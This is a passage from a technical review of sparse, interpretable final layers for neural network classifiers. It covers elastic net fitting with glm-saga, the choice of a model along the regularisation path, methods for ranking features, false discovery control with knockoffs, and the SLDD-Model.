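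$$\text{Prox}_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2}(\beta) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\beta-\lambda_1}{1+\lambda_2} & \text{if } \beta > \lambda_1 \\[2mm] \dfrac{\beta+\lambda_1}{1+\lambda_2} & \text{if } \beta < -\lambda_1 \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the absolute penalty and $\lambda_2$ the squared penalty, each multiplied by the size of the step. Suppose they are 0.05 and 0.001. A weight of 0.12 becomes (0.12 − 0.05) / 1.001, or about 0.07, and a weight of −0.12 becomes about −0.07. A weight of 0.03 lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so it becomes zero.

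Wong and colleagues print the second condition as $\beta < \lambda_1$, without the minus sign. This must be a misprint, because it would turn 0.03 into about 0.08, and hardly any weight would reach zero. The corresponding formula in the guide to glmnet, a widely used package for such fits, treats positive and negative weights symmetrically. The tests supplied with *glm saga* also compare its results with those of another established library.

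The 0.07 is the result of only one move, and the next step on the loss may raise the weight again. The weight settles where the two moves balance. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005), which introduced the method, showed that the same formula gives the final weights directly in linear regression with uncorrelated features. This makes a small regularisation path easy to follow. Suppose, for illustration, that four uncorrelated features would have weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03 without any penalty. An absolute penalty of 0.3 leaves only the first feature with a nonzero weight, 0.2 leaves two, 0.05 leaves three and 0.01 leaves all four.

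The penalty makes the surviving weights too small, and the weaker ones lose proportionally more. At a penalty of 0.05, a weight of 0.40 loses about an eighth of its size and a weight of 0.12 loses over 40%. Contributions in a sparse layer therefore tend to understate the weaker features.

### The regularisation path

In linear regression, the highest useful value of $\lambda$ is the largest correlation between any feature and the target, divided by $\alpha$. At that value every weight is zero, and just below it the first feature gets a nonzero weight. Wong and colleagues fit the model at 100 values of $\lambda$, from this maximum down to a thousandth of it, each about 7% below the one before. By default, their software then adds one more fit with no penalty, which uses every feature.

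Each class has its own weights, so a feature can have a nonzero weight for "hummingbird" and a zero weight for "bee". A layer with 20 features per class may therefore still use most of the 2,048 features across all classes. The software has an option that penalises all of a feature's weights as a group, which keeps or drops the feature for every class at once. This would suit an analyst who has to name each feature and so wants a short list for the whole classifier.

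Wong and colleagues also treat the order in which features enter as a rough sign of their usefulness. In their image classifier examples, features that entered early looked more like the object than those that entered late. However, a useful feature can enter late, or never, if a similar one entered first.

### When two features carry the same evidence

Suppose two neurons that respond to bird feeders are exact copies of each other, and the best total weight for them is 1. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 whether one neuron has all the weight or the two share it, so the lasso has no unique solution. The sum of the squared weights is 1 if one neuron has all the weight but 0.5 if they share it equally, so adding any squared penalty, however small, gives the copies equal weights.

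Real features are similar without being identical. Zou and Hastie proved that in linear regression the gap between the weights of two features, if both are non-zero with the same sign, is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. The limit tightens as the features become more alike, but it loosens as the squared penalty gets smaller. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the squared penalty has only a hundredth of the total, so the limit may be too loose to matter.

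To illustrate the difference, suppose the neurons for red plastic and glass tubes have correlations of 0.50 and 0.49 with the label "hummingbird", and 0.98 with each other. The numbers are again illustrative, and for simplicity the fit is a linear regression on these two features.

| $\alpha$ | Red plastic enters at $\lambda$ | Glass tube enters at $\lambda$ | Weights at $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
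| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.23 and 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.25 and 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | never | 0.30 and 0 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the second neuron enters soon after the first. At 0.99 it never enters, although it is almost as good a cue, because once red plastic is in the model, the glass tube improves the fit too little to offset its own penalty. Wong and colleagues write that the squared term makes highly correlated features enter the path at the same time, but the example shows that this need not happen at 0.99, the setting in their code. The glmnet guide likewise describes fits with $\alpha$ just below 1 as performing much like the lasso, without its erratic behaviour under extreme correlations, whereas a value of 0.5 tends to keep or drop whole groups of correlated features.

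An $\alpha$ near 1 therefore gives an analyst the shortest list of neurons, but each neuron listed may stand for several similar ones that are left out. Lowering $\alpha$ includes more of these and makes the list longer.

### Fitting at the scale of ImageNet

Existing software could not fit such a path for ImageNet in reasonable time. The glmnet package adjusts one weight at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through the weights until they stop changing. This works well for small problems, but a graphics processor speeds it up little because each adjustment depends on the one before. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, runs well on such hardware but works poorly with the absolute penalty. It estimates the direction of each step from a small batch of examples, and these estimates are so noisy that the steps must become very small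 before the weights settle.

Wong and colleagues combined glmnet's regularisation path with SAGA, a method that reduces this noise. Their solver, glm-saga, remembers the last gradient it computed for every training example (the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest). For each new batch it computes

$$g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{stored}} + g_{\text{average}}$$

where the first two terms are the new and remembered gradients of the batch, and the third is the average of the remembered gradients over all examples. Near the solution, the new and remembered gradients of a batch are almost equal, so they cancel and leave the steady average. The solver can then keep a fixed step size and still settle.

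Storing a full gradient for every example would take too much memory. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, each gradient has about two million entries. ImageNet has more than a million training images, and at four bytes per number, the gradients for a million images would fill about 8 terabytes. But in a linear classifier, the gradient for one example and one class is the list of features multiplied by a single number, the error. The error is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. The solver stores only these errors, 1,000 per image, and recomputes the gradients from the errors and the features. The errors for a million images take about 4 gigabytes.

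The trick requires moving the squared penalty from the gradient step into the thresholding step, so the published proof of fast convergence no longer strictly applies. Wong and colleagues found that the solver still converges well.

The path also saves time because the solver uses a warm start: it begins each fit from the solution for the previous value of $\lambda$, which is usually close to the new solution. For ImageNet, it moves to the next value when the training loss has not improved by more than 0.0001 for five passes through the data.

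To time the solver, Wong and colleagues fitted a full path for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. With all 50,000 training images, glm-saga took 33 minutes and glmnet 776, or nearly 13 hours. With only 1,000 images, glmnet was faster, at 2 minutes against 9, but glm-saga was faster from 3,000 images on. These times reflect hardware as well as method, because glmnet ran on a six-core processor and glm-saga on a graphics card. Still, glmnet's time grew far faster with the amount of data. A standard optimiser took about four hours on the same task for a single value of $\lambda$. The full ImageNet path took glm-saga about six hours.

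Researchers still use the solver. For example, *Show and Tell* (2025) uses it to fit the final layer of an image classifier with the same kind of penalty.

### Choosing one model from the path

Wong and colleagues keep the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the best on the path. They call this threshold illustrative and say it should vary with the application. The following numbers, also illustrative, show how much the choice of layer depends on the threshold.

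| Features per class | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 66.0% |
| 10 | 71.0% |
| 20 | 75.5% |
| 60 | 78.5% |
| 2,048 | 80.0% |

With a threshold of 5 points, the analyst keeps the layer with 20 features per class. A threshold of 2 points gives 60 features, and a threshold of 10 points gives 10. The shorter list is easier to read, but it describes a classifier that makes more mistakes, including some that the original network does not make.

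The released code differs from the published rule in two ways. Its default threshold is 6 points, and it picks the most accurate layer at or below the threshold instead of the sparsest one above it. In the table, the code would pick the layer with 10 features. The difference is smaller on a real path with 100 models, but the code's defaults should still produce a somewhat sparser and less accurate layer than the paper describes.

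The loss on new data can also differ a lot from 5 points. The sparse layer was 1.8 points below the dense one on ImageNet test images and 8.5 points below for a classifier of threatening comments, but 4.4 points above for a classifier of insulting comments. One likely reason is that the validation examples come from the data used to train the network, so its features fit them unusually well. Choosing the sparse layer using examples the network has never seen would be more reliable, if there are enough of them.

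Another rule, available in the glmnet package, is to choose the strongest penalty whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. Cross-validation repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The rule suits someone who wants no clear loss of accuracy. But with a million images, the standard error would be tiny, so the chosen model would probably use many more features than a person could inspect.

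Other researchers fix the number of features instead. Many of them work on concept bottleneck models, which first compute scores for named concepts and then classify from those scores alone. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) sets $\lambda$ so that each class has 25 to 35 non-zero weights on average. *VLG-CBM* (2024) takes the model on the path closest to a target, such as five weights per class, and then removes the smallest weights until the average matches the target. A few classes still use noticeably more than five. A fixed number makes models easier to compare and keeps the number of weights to read manageable, but it doesn't limit the loss of accuracy. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compared several methods at about 30 weights per class and found that simply making the standard classifier sparse performed poorly.

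It may also be better to count the contributions to each prediction than the non-zero weights. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) counts how many contributions it takes, on average, to cover a set share of each prediction, such as 95%. A class can then have many non-zero weights as long as only a few matter in any one photograph. At an average of five contributions per prediction, the ImageNet model used 2,572 concepts in total, compared with 2,343 when each class was limited to five weights. This measure suits someone who wants to explain single decisions, but the number of weights is more relevant for describing a whole class, because a reader has to go through all of them.

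### Keeping only the top features

Instead of fitting a new layer, an analyst could read the largest weights in the old one. The credit industry already uses explanations of this sort, which give an applicant the main reasons for a decision. Wong and colleagues tested how much such a list leaves out. For both dense and sparse layers, they measured the accuracy with only the features that had the largest weights, 10 for images and 5 for text, and then with only the remaining features.

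| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top | Dense: rest | Sparse: all | Sparse: top | Sparse: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Places-10 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| SST | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Severely toxic comments | 71.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 67.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

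All figures are percentages. SST is a set of sentences labelled positive or negative, and Places-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bridges and volcanoes. Guessing would score 50% on the two text tasks and 10% on Places-10.

The difference is most striking on SST, where the dense layer's top five features do only slightly better than guessing and removing them barely changes its accuracy. Explaining this classifier through its five largest weights would therefore describe features it hardly needs. The sparse layer keeps all its accuracy with only its top five features and loses nearly all of it without them. The gap is smaller on ImageNet, where keeping only the top features lowers accuracy by 15.5 points for the dense layer and 2.4 for the sparse one.

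Some of this follows from how the layers are built. A sparse layer with five features or fewer loses nothing when the test keeps the top five, while a dense layer loses more than 99% of its weights. The test measures whether a short list of weights accounts for the layer's decisions, which an analyst needs to know before relying on the list. It is weak evidence of how much information the dense layer's top features contain, because it doesn't refit their weights, which were fitted to work alongside all the others. A new fit on those features might do much better.

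Places-10 is a counterexample, because the sparse layer is 5.9 points less accurate than the dense one, and the dense layer's top ten features already match its full accuracy. But the other 2,038 features reach 81.2% without those ten, so the ten are sufficient for the task but not necessary. With only ten classes to tell apart, many small sets of features would probably be sufficient. The sparse layer gives a list of features that is both sufficient and necessary for its own decisions, but it is a less accurate classifier.

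Sparsity does not guarantee that the top few features are enough. In the adversarially trained model, the sparse layer's accuracy falls from 60.0% to 45.8% with only ten features. Wong and colleagues used 39 features per class on average in a similar layer for this network, so a list of ten would cover only about a quarter of them. They also tested 12 classifiers of toxic comments. With only the top five features, every dense layer scored between 50% and 58%, at or near chance. Most of the sparse layers kept much of their accuracy, but three fell to exactly 50%. The number of features needed can differ even between classifiers of the same kind, but one extra measurement shows whether a list of a given length is long enough.

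### Would a refit choose the same features?

In the feeder example, the fit at $\alpha = 0.99$ kept red plastic rather than the glass tube because its correlation with the label was slightly higher (0.50 versus 0.49). A slightly different sample of photographs could reverse the two, putting glass tubes on the analyst's list instead of red plastic. Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net partly for this reason, writing that the lasso "does not care which one is selected" from a highly correlated group.

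The same thing happens with real data. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) describes a lasso that selected four genes from a medical dataset. Refits on resampled data selected other genes, including one that had a correlation of 0.978 with one of the original four. But an unstable list can still contain dependable genes. PRC1 was the most dependable of the four, and its estimated effect stayed clearly different from zero in the main analyses.

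In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) fitted lasso classifiers to predict from a language model's neurons whether the model's answer to a question is false. Out of 348,160 neurons, the fits selected 22 across three sets of questions, and 19 of those had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the fit had left out. When they refitted on resampled data, the average overlap between two selections was 0.45 to 0.69, where overlap is the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. For two lists of ten, an overlap of 0.47 means about six shared neurons. They also ranked the neurons with a ridge fit, which spreads weight across similar features. When the lasso selected k neurons, at most a quarter of them were among the top k in the ridge ranking.

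Even so, the classifiers worked. On biomedical questions, the AUC was 0.97 even though all eight selected neurons had close correlates. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the fit has found the only relevant neurons, or even the main ones.

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, got more consistent selections. They fitted lasso classifiers to 9,216 activations of BERT, an older language model, to distinguish human-written from AI-written text. They ran 15 fits for each of six text generators, and the average overlap between the sets of selected activations was 0.67 to 0.76. For each generator, 45 to 62 activations were selected in at least 12 of the 15 fits, and classifiers that used only those were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate.

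The test was easier to pass, however. Any two of their training sets shared roughly three quarters or more of their texts, which is more than two resampled datasets usually share. The researchers had also chosen the penalty and the amount of data to make the selections as stable as possible. This is a sensible way to set a penalty, but the overlap reflects careful tuning and may not hold at a default setting. They also had 7,500 texts per generator, while Cavus and colleagues started from 2,000 questions per set and many times more neurons.

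ImageNet has more than a million images for 2,048 features, so a sparse layer there should vary less between refits than either of these. But even with more data, the layer can leave out useful features. In the feeder example, with enough photographs, every refit would select red plastic because it is very slightly the better cue, and would omit a neuron that is nearly as good. Blicharz and Grunwald found similar redundancy. When they fixed the selected activations at their average values, a classifier that used all 9,216 activations stayed about as accurate as before, because other activations carried the same information.

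Checking for this takes little time compared with the rest of the work. Cavus and colleagues recommend at least five refits on resampled data, and treat an average overlap below 0.7 as a warning. Five refits of a full ImageNet path would take about 30 hours at the speed of the original solver, and less if the analyst refits only around the chosen value of $\lambda$. They also suggest looking up the closest correlates of each selected feature, which needs no new fit. An analyst can list these correlates next to the feature, along with how often the feature appeared in the refits. Dropping near-duplicates before the fit would make the selection more stable, but the dropped neurons would still be active in the original network. If the list shows only the red-plastic neuron and the analyst switches it off in that network, the glass-tube neuron can still make the classifier predict a hummingbird.

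## Ranking features when the classifier is left unchanged

To explain the classifier already in use rather than a sparse replacement, an analyst can keep its dense layer, rank the existing features for each class and study only the top few. This takes little computing, but different ranking methods can put entirely different features first.

### Weight size and mean contribution

The simplest score is the size of the feature's weight for the class, $|w_{kj}|$. This is how far the logit of class $k$ moves when the feature rises by one unit, and it can be computed without data. But a weight depends on the scale of its feature, which is why Wong and colleagues standardised the features before their fit. Multiplying the weight by the feature's standard deviation removes this dependence. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) does the equivalent for autoencoder units,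 converting their activations to standard deviations from the mean before ranking the units by their weights in a lasso model. Those weights also change with the number of units in the model, so the final ranking uses each unit's median position over several fits.

Even a standardised weight ignores whether the feature is active in photographs of the class. Singla and Feizi rank by mean contribution instead:

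$$\text{IV}_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar f_{kj}, \qquad \bar f_{kj} = \frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{x \in P_k} f_j(x)$$

Here $P_k$ is the set of training images that the model assigns to class $k$. The mean contributions of all the features, plus the bias, add up to the average logit, so an analyst can use the score to see which features supply most of a typical logit. Singla and Feizi keep the top five per class. Neuhaus and colleagues found that averaging over the images labelled $k$, rather than those predicted as $k$, gives the same top five.

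The formula leaves out the other classes. A feature that adds 1.5 to every class's logit would rank high for all of them without affecting the prediction, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. To find which features separate hummingbirds from bees, an analyst can replace $w_{kj}$ with the difference between the two classes' weights.

Another common score is the effect of ablation, meaning how much the output changes when the analyst sets a feature to zero. For a feature in the next-to-last layer, this equals the feature's contribution to the logit, because zeroing the feature lowers the logit by exactly that amount. For autoencoder units in earlier layers, the analyst has to run the rest of the network to measure the effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* recommends selecting such units for reproducibility as well as effect, which doesn't require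 retraining the autoencoder.

### Variation within the class

A mean hides anything that appears in only a few photographs, such as the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues look for variation within the class instead, using the class-wise components described earlier. The variance along component $l$ is proportional to its eigenvalue, and they keep the 128 components with the largest eigenvalues. For each one, they then synthesise an image by starting from plain grey, $g$, and changing it in 200 steps to raise the component's contribution:

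$$z_{kl} = g + \underset{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \alpha_{kl}(g + \delta)$$

They rank the 128 images by the probability that the classifier gives class $k$ when shown $z_{kl}$, and keep the top ten.

The variance measures how much photographs of the class differ along a component, and the probability suggests whether that component could trigger the class on its own. The synthesis starts from a grey image with no bird in it, so if the result shows a feeder and the classifier is confident of "hummingbird", the feeder was enough without a bird. Singla and Feizi start from photographs that already show the feature, which makes it harder to judge whether the feature is enough by itself. Starting from grey only works with an adversarially trained model, because the same optimisation on an ordinary one produces what looks like noise.

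The first cut mainly saves work, since the eigenvalues fall quickly, but it favours common cues. A cue in 1% of the photographs has about a thirteenth of the variance of an equally strong cue in 15% of them, so it could fall outside the top 128.

### Features that accompany errors

An analyst who mainly wants to find mistakes can rank features by how well they predict them. Singla and colleagues do this in a method they call Barlow. Let $E$ be 1 when the classifier gets an image wrong and 0 when it gets it right. The score is the mutual information between the feature and $E$:

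$$I(f_j; E) = H(E) - H(E \mid f_j)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score measures how much knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about whether the classifier is wrong. Singla and colleagues keep the top 20 features and fit a small decision tree that separates errors from correct answers. They chose mutual information because decision trees use the same measure to select splits.

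They compute the score within one group of images at a time. Grouping by true label shows which features accompany missed hummingbirds, while grouping by predicted label shows which accompany false alarms. The features can come from a different network than the one under study, and theirs usually did. The ranking then describes the photographs on which the classifier fails, but not necessarily any feature the classifier uses.

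This method can miss features that the classifier relies on when it makes few or no errors. Mutual information can't exceed $H(E)$, which is zero if the classifier is always right. Suppose that every hummingbird in the dataset sits at a feeder, and the classifier recognises them all by the feeder alone. It makes no errors in that group, so every feature scores zero, including the feeder. A few errors raise the limit on scores only slightly, to about 0.08 bits at 99% accuracy. Singla and Feizi made this objection to the earlier method, which is why their own ranking ignores errors.

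Grouping images by predicted label would expose the feeder only if the dataset also contained feeders without hummingbirds, and ImageNet has few such pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that monitoring test accuracy can't detect this kind of failure, so developers are likely to notice it only after deployment.

Kerrigan and colleagues rank autoencoder units by particular kinds of error. Let $S_m$ be the set of articles in which unit $m$ is active on at least one token. For a predicted class $p$ and a true class $t$, the score is

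$$r_m(p,t) = \frac{\text{number of articles in } S_m \text{ with prediction } p \text{ and label } t}{\text{number of articles in } S_m}$$

With $p$ set to Business and $t$ to Sci/Tech, the top units are those that most often accompany that mistake. Either setting can also be "Any", which covers every class, or "Different", which covers every class except the one chosen for the other setting. Setting one to "Any" and the other to "Different" ranks the units by overall error rate.

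The score counts a weak activation the same as a strong one, although weak activations are noisier. It is also unreliable for rare units. A unit that is active in two articles, both misclassified, scores 100% and outranks a unit with 80 errors in 200 articles. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found the same problem with a different score. The strongest tokens of the twelve "most selective" units occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, too few for an experiment. Ranking units by how often they were active also failed, because it returned only units whose strongest token was "the".

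A minimum count fixes the first problem. For example, *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) considers only units active in at least 5% of the sequences of interest. An analyst looking for a rare cue would need a lower threshold.

What looks like a classifier error can also be a mistake in the label. Some of the doctoral students who tried Kerrigan and colleagues' tool found units with high error rates where the model's errors seemed reasonable. They couldn't tell from the short excerpts on screen whether the model or the label was wrong.

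### An example where the rankings disagree

The following illustrative numbers describe 100 photographs of hummingbirds, 20 of which the classifier gets wrong. For simplicity, every score uses a single feature and the same photographs.

| Feature | Weight | Mean value | Mean contribution | Variance of contribution | Information about errors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2.0** | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
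| B | 0.5 | 3.0 | **1.50** | 0.01 | 0 |
| Feeder | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.36 | **0.73** | 0.05 |
| Leaves | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | **0.13** |

Feature A equals 0.1 in every photograph, so it adds only 0.2 to the logit despite its large weight. Feature B has a quarter of A's weight but contributes more than seven times as much on average. It is 2.8 in half of the photographs and 3.2 in the other half, with ten errors in each half. The feeder feature is 2.0 in 15 photographs, all of which the classifier gets right, and zero in the rest. The leaves feature is 1.0 in the 50 photographs where leaves partly cover the bird, which include 18 of the 20 errors.

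Each score ranks a different feature first. To explain a typical hummingbird decision, the analyst should start with B. To explain why the classifier calls a bee a hummingbird, the analyst needs the feeder feature, which only the variance ranks first. The leaves feature shows where the classifier misses hummingbirds, but it doesn't cause those errors. Its weight is positive, so it slightly raises the hummingbird score. The errors presumably occur because the leaves hide the beak. A classifier that ignored leaves would do no better on these photographs.

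Despite its large weight, feature A has little effect on the hummingbird logit for these photographs. If a new camera raised the feature's value to 1.5, though, it would add 3 points to that logit. Features with large weights are therefore worth checking before using a classifier on a new kind of input.

### Several neurons, one meaning

Ranking by mean contribution treats each feature separately, so neurons that all respond to the same thing can fill the list. Neuhaus and colleagues found that three of the top five neurons for "badger" had the same five top photographs. For "groom", four of the five neurons responded to nearly the same thing, yet people had labelled three of them spurious and one core. The top five components for "groom" in the same network were more varied, and included separate ones for the bride, for ceilings and lamps, and for trees.

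Components overlap less than neurons do because their directions are at right angles and their values are uncorrelated across the class. Neuhaus and colleagues counted how often a photograph was in the top five for two different features. The worst class had 28 such matches for neurons and 10 for components. The components' photographs were also more varied on all three measures of visual similarity that the paper used. The count is better evidence, because the similarity measures are designed for small changes and near-copies and may mean little for clearly different pictures.

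Duplicate features waste labelers' time and can push a spurious feature off a short list. But they are useful for repairs, because an analyst who wants to remove the feeder's influence has to find both the red-plastic and the glass-tube neuron, and a ranking by mean contribution can list both. A sensible compromise is to group neurons whose contributions rise and fall together, label one from each group, and keep a record of the others.

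### How many features to keep

The methods above keep five, ten or 20 features, mostly to limit the work for people. Singla and Feizi's results suggest that five is too few for finding spurious features. They found at least 19 spurious features at each of the first five ranks, and more at the fourth and fifth than at the first three, so there is no reason to expect none at the sixth.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, replaces the fixed number with a rule. The task there was to find the autoencoder units that represent a named object, such as a horse, inside an image generator, in order to remove the object from pictures or add it. After ranking the units, Baker trains a probe on the top $k$ of them to separate patches of the image that show the object from patches that don't. The number to keep is

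$$k^* = \min\{\,k \le 64 : \text{acc}(P_k) \ge 0.95 \cdot \text{acc}(P_{\text{all}})\,\}$$

where $P_k$ is the probe on the top $k$ units, $P_{\text{all}}$ is a probe on all 5,120, and both accuracies come from held-out images. If the full probe is 90% accurate, the target is 85.5%. A binary search finds the answer quickly. If seven units are enough and six are not, the search tries 32, 16, 8, 4, 6 and 7, which takes six probes instead of up to 64.

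The search assumes that adding units never lowers accuracy. Baker logs every value it tries so that users can check this. If no value reaches the target, the rule keeps 64, so a result of 64 may mean that the target was not reached.

Baker measured how well editing the chosen units removed objects while leaving others intact. Changing nothing would score about 0.5. ESSI scored 0.833 with the edit strength set automatically. SAeUron, an older method that generates many images to find the best number of units and edit strength, scored 0.960 but needed about 9,000 times as much computing.

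The rule needs changes before it suits a classifier. Only about one ImageNet photograph in a thousand shows a hummingbird, so a probe that always answered "no" would be 99.9% accurate, and the rule would stop at one feature. The analyst should use equal numbers of photographs with and without hummingbirds, or measure AUC. The probe also fits its own weights, so it shows how many features are enough to recognise a hummingbird, not how many the classifier uses. To measure how many the classifier uses, the analyst can keep the classifier's original weights, fix all features except the selected ones at their averages, and count how many decisions stay the same.

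Even then, the smallest sufficient set is unsuitable for an audit because it can leave out spurious features. If the beak and feathers are enough for 95% of the accuracy, the search stops before it reaches the feeder. An analyst should continue down the ranking until several features in a row turn out to be core.

### False discoveries

A feature's contribution to the logit is calculated directly, but its link with errors or labels is estimated from a sample, so some links will be coincidences. Suppose an analyst tests 32,768 autoencoder units for a link with sentiment, and the test passes 5% of unrelated units. If 100 units are truly related and all of them pass, about 1,630 unrelated units also pass, making up 94% of the selected list. The false discovery rate is the expected share of such false entries in a selected list.

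Barlow has no such test, so its top 20 always contains 20 features, related or not. But Singla and colleagues then look for branches of the decision tree with an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the group's average. They use ImageNet's training images, about 1,300 per class, so a branch might hold 400. If the true error rate were 20%, chance would typically move the rate in such a branch by only about 2 points. The validation set has 50 images per class, so a branch might hold 15, and chance would typically move its rate by about 10 points. Branches would then often reach the threshold by chance.

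A simple way to guard against features that rank highly by chance is to rank them on one part of the data and test them on another. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) does this, and also compares each candidate with units that are active about as often. The standard correction for testing many features is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $i$ where the p-value is at most $q\,i/m$, and selects everything up to that position, where $q$ is the false discovery rate the analyst will accept. The protein study applied it to 16,384 units with $q = 0.001$.

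Benjamini-Hochberg is easy to apply, but that study used it to test each unit separately, so a unit with no information of its own can pass if it is correlated with an informative one.

### Model-X knockoffs

Knockoffs are a way to test whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced the Model-X version. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied it to autoencoder units in four steps.

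1. For each unit, generate a synthetic copy, the knockoff. It has the same correlations with the other units as the original has, but the program generates it without looking at the labels.
2. Fit one lasso classifier to all the originals and knockoffs together.
3. Compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, the size of the original's weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Select every unit whose $W_j$ is at least $\tau$, which is the smallest $t$ that satisfies

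$$\frac{1 + L(t)}{G(t)} \le q$$

Here $G(t)$ is the number of units that score $t$ or more, and $L(t)$ is the number that score $-t$ or less. The threshold works because a useless unit is as likely to rank below its knockoff as above it, so $L(t)$ estimates how many of the $G(t)$ units are useless. Adding one to the numerator makes the estimate more conservative.

Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The autoencoder had 32,768 units, and the test covered the 512 most active. With $q$ at 10%, the test selected 129 units at a threshold of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 units had a $W_j$ of −0.158 or lower.

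The 10% is only a target here, because the guarantee requires the exact distribution of the features and Enkhbayar approximated it with a Gaussian (bell curve). A Gaussian describes autoencoder units badly because they are zero most of the time. One of the top selected units was active on only 5.2% of the inputs, while a Gaussian copy would almost never be exactly zero. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that the false discovery rate rises in proportion to the errors in the estimated distribution, so a good approximation raises it only slightly. Enkhbayar did not measure how good the Gaussian approximation was.

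Some of the paper's conclusions go too far. Enkhbayar reports that the average $W_j$ of the selected units is 5.4 times the average size of $W_j$ among the rejected ones, and treats this as evidence that the selection works. But sorting any list by a score and cutting it at a threshold produces such a gap. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* avoids this mistake. All its top-ranked units passed the threshold, and it declines to count that as a result. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the units carry no relevant signal and that those with strongly negative scores are misleading. But a rejected unit may duplicate another one, and the method depends on useless units getting some negative scores by chance. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on its own training data, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would do on new sentences.

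Near-duplicate units are a problem for knockoffs. If two units are almost identical, neither adds much beyond the other, and each one's knockoff must closely resemble the original. The test can therefore miss both. Enkhbayar used one setting to control how far every knockoff could differ from its original, so a single near-duplicate pair could weaken the test for all 512 units.

The test also used the sentiment labels, not a classifier's decisions, so it looks for units that carry information about sentiment, whether or not any classifier uses them. An analyst could replace the labels with a classifier's predictions or errors. Keeping only the most active units would still leave out rare cues, but it shouldn't create false discoveries, because the units are selected without using the labels.

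Knockoffs can't certify a very short list either. The numerator of the estimated false discovery rate is at least one, so at a 10% limit the method selects at least ten units or none. For a list of five, the analyst would have to accept a 20% limit. Testing the five units on held-out data is simpler and doesn't require a model of how the features are distributed.

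## Training a network to decide with about five features per class

The methods so far leave the learned features unchanged, which limits how short the list of features for each class can be. *Take 5* reports that a sparse layer using at most five of a ResNet-50's frozen features per class reaches only 58.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the dense layer. The network learned these features for use in large groups, so five of them carry too little information about a class. In a series of papers from 2022 to 2026, Thomas Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore fix a short list for each class first, then train the network further until its features suit the list.

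### The SLDD-Model

The first version is the SLDD-Model (Sparse Low-Dimensional Decision). Each class uses five features on average, and all the classes together use only 50. Building it takes four steps.

1. Train an ordinary dense network with an extra loss that pushes its features to respond to different parts of the image.
2. Select 50 of the features, one at a time.
3. Fit a sparse layer on those 50 and trim it to an average of five features per class.
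4. Fix this layer and train the rest of the network for another 40 passes through the data.

For the second step, the researchers adapt glm-saga, the solver described earlier. They lower the penalty until one new feature enters the model, add that feature to the list, and start again with the chosen features already in the model. A near-copy of a chosen feature is then unlikely to enter next, as in the elastic net fits. For the third step, they take a layer with up to ten features per class and remove the smallest weights until the classes average five features each.

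The extra loss in the first step is the feature diversity loss. It works on the grids that the network averages into features. Let $m_j(p)$ be the value at position $p$ in the grid of feature $j$, and let $\hat k$ be the predicted class. The loss uses the quantity

$$\hat s_j(p) = \frac{e^{m_j(p)}}{\sum_{p'} e^{m_j(p')}} \cdot \frac{f_j}{\max_i f_i} \cdot \frac{|w_{\hat k j}|}{\|w_{\hat k}\|_2}$$

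The first factor turns the grid into shares that add up to one. The other two shrink features that are weak in this image or have little weight for the predicted class. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_p \max_j \hat s_j(p)$$

Only the largest value at each position is added to the sum. Suppose two equally active features have equal weights and each responds at a single position, with a value of about 0.7 there. If both respond to the bird's head, the sum is about 0.7, but if one responds to the head and the other to the tail, it is about 1.4. Training favours the second arrangement because it lowers the loss.

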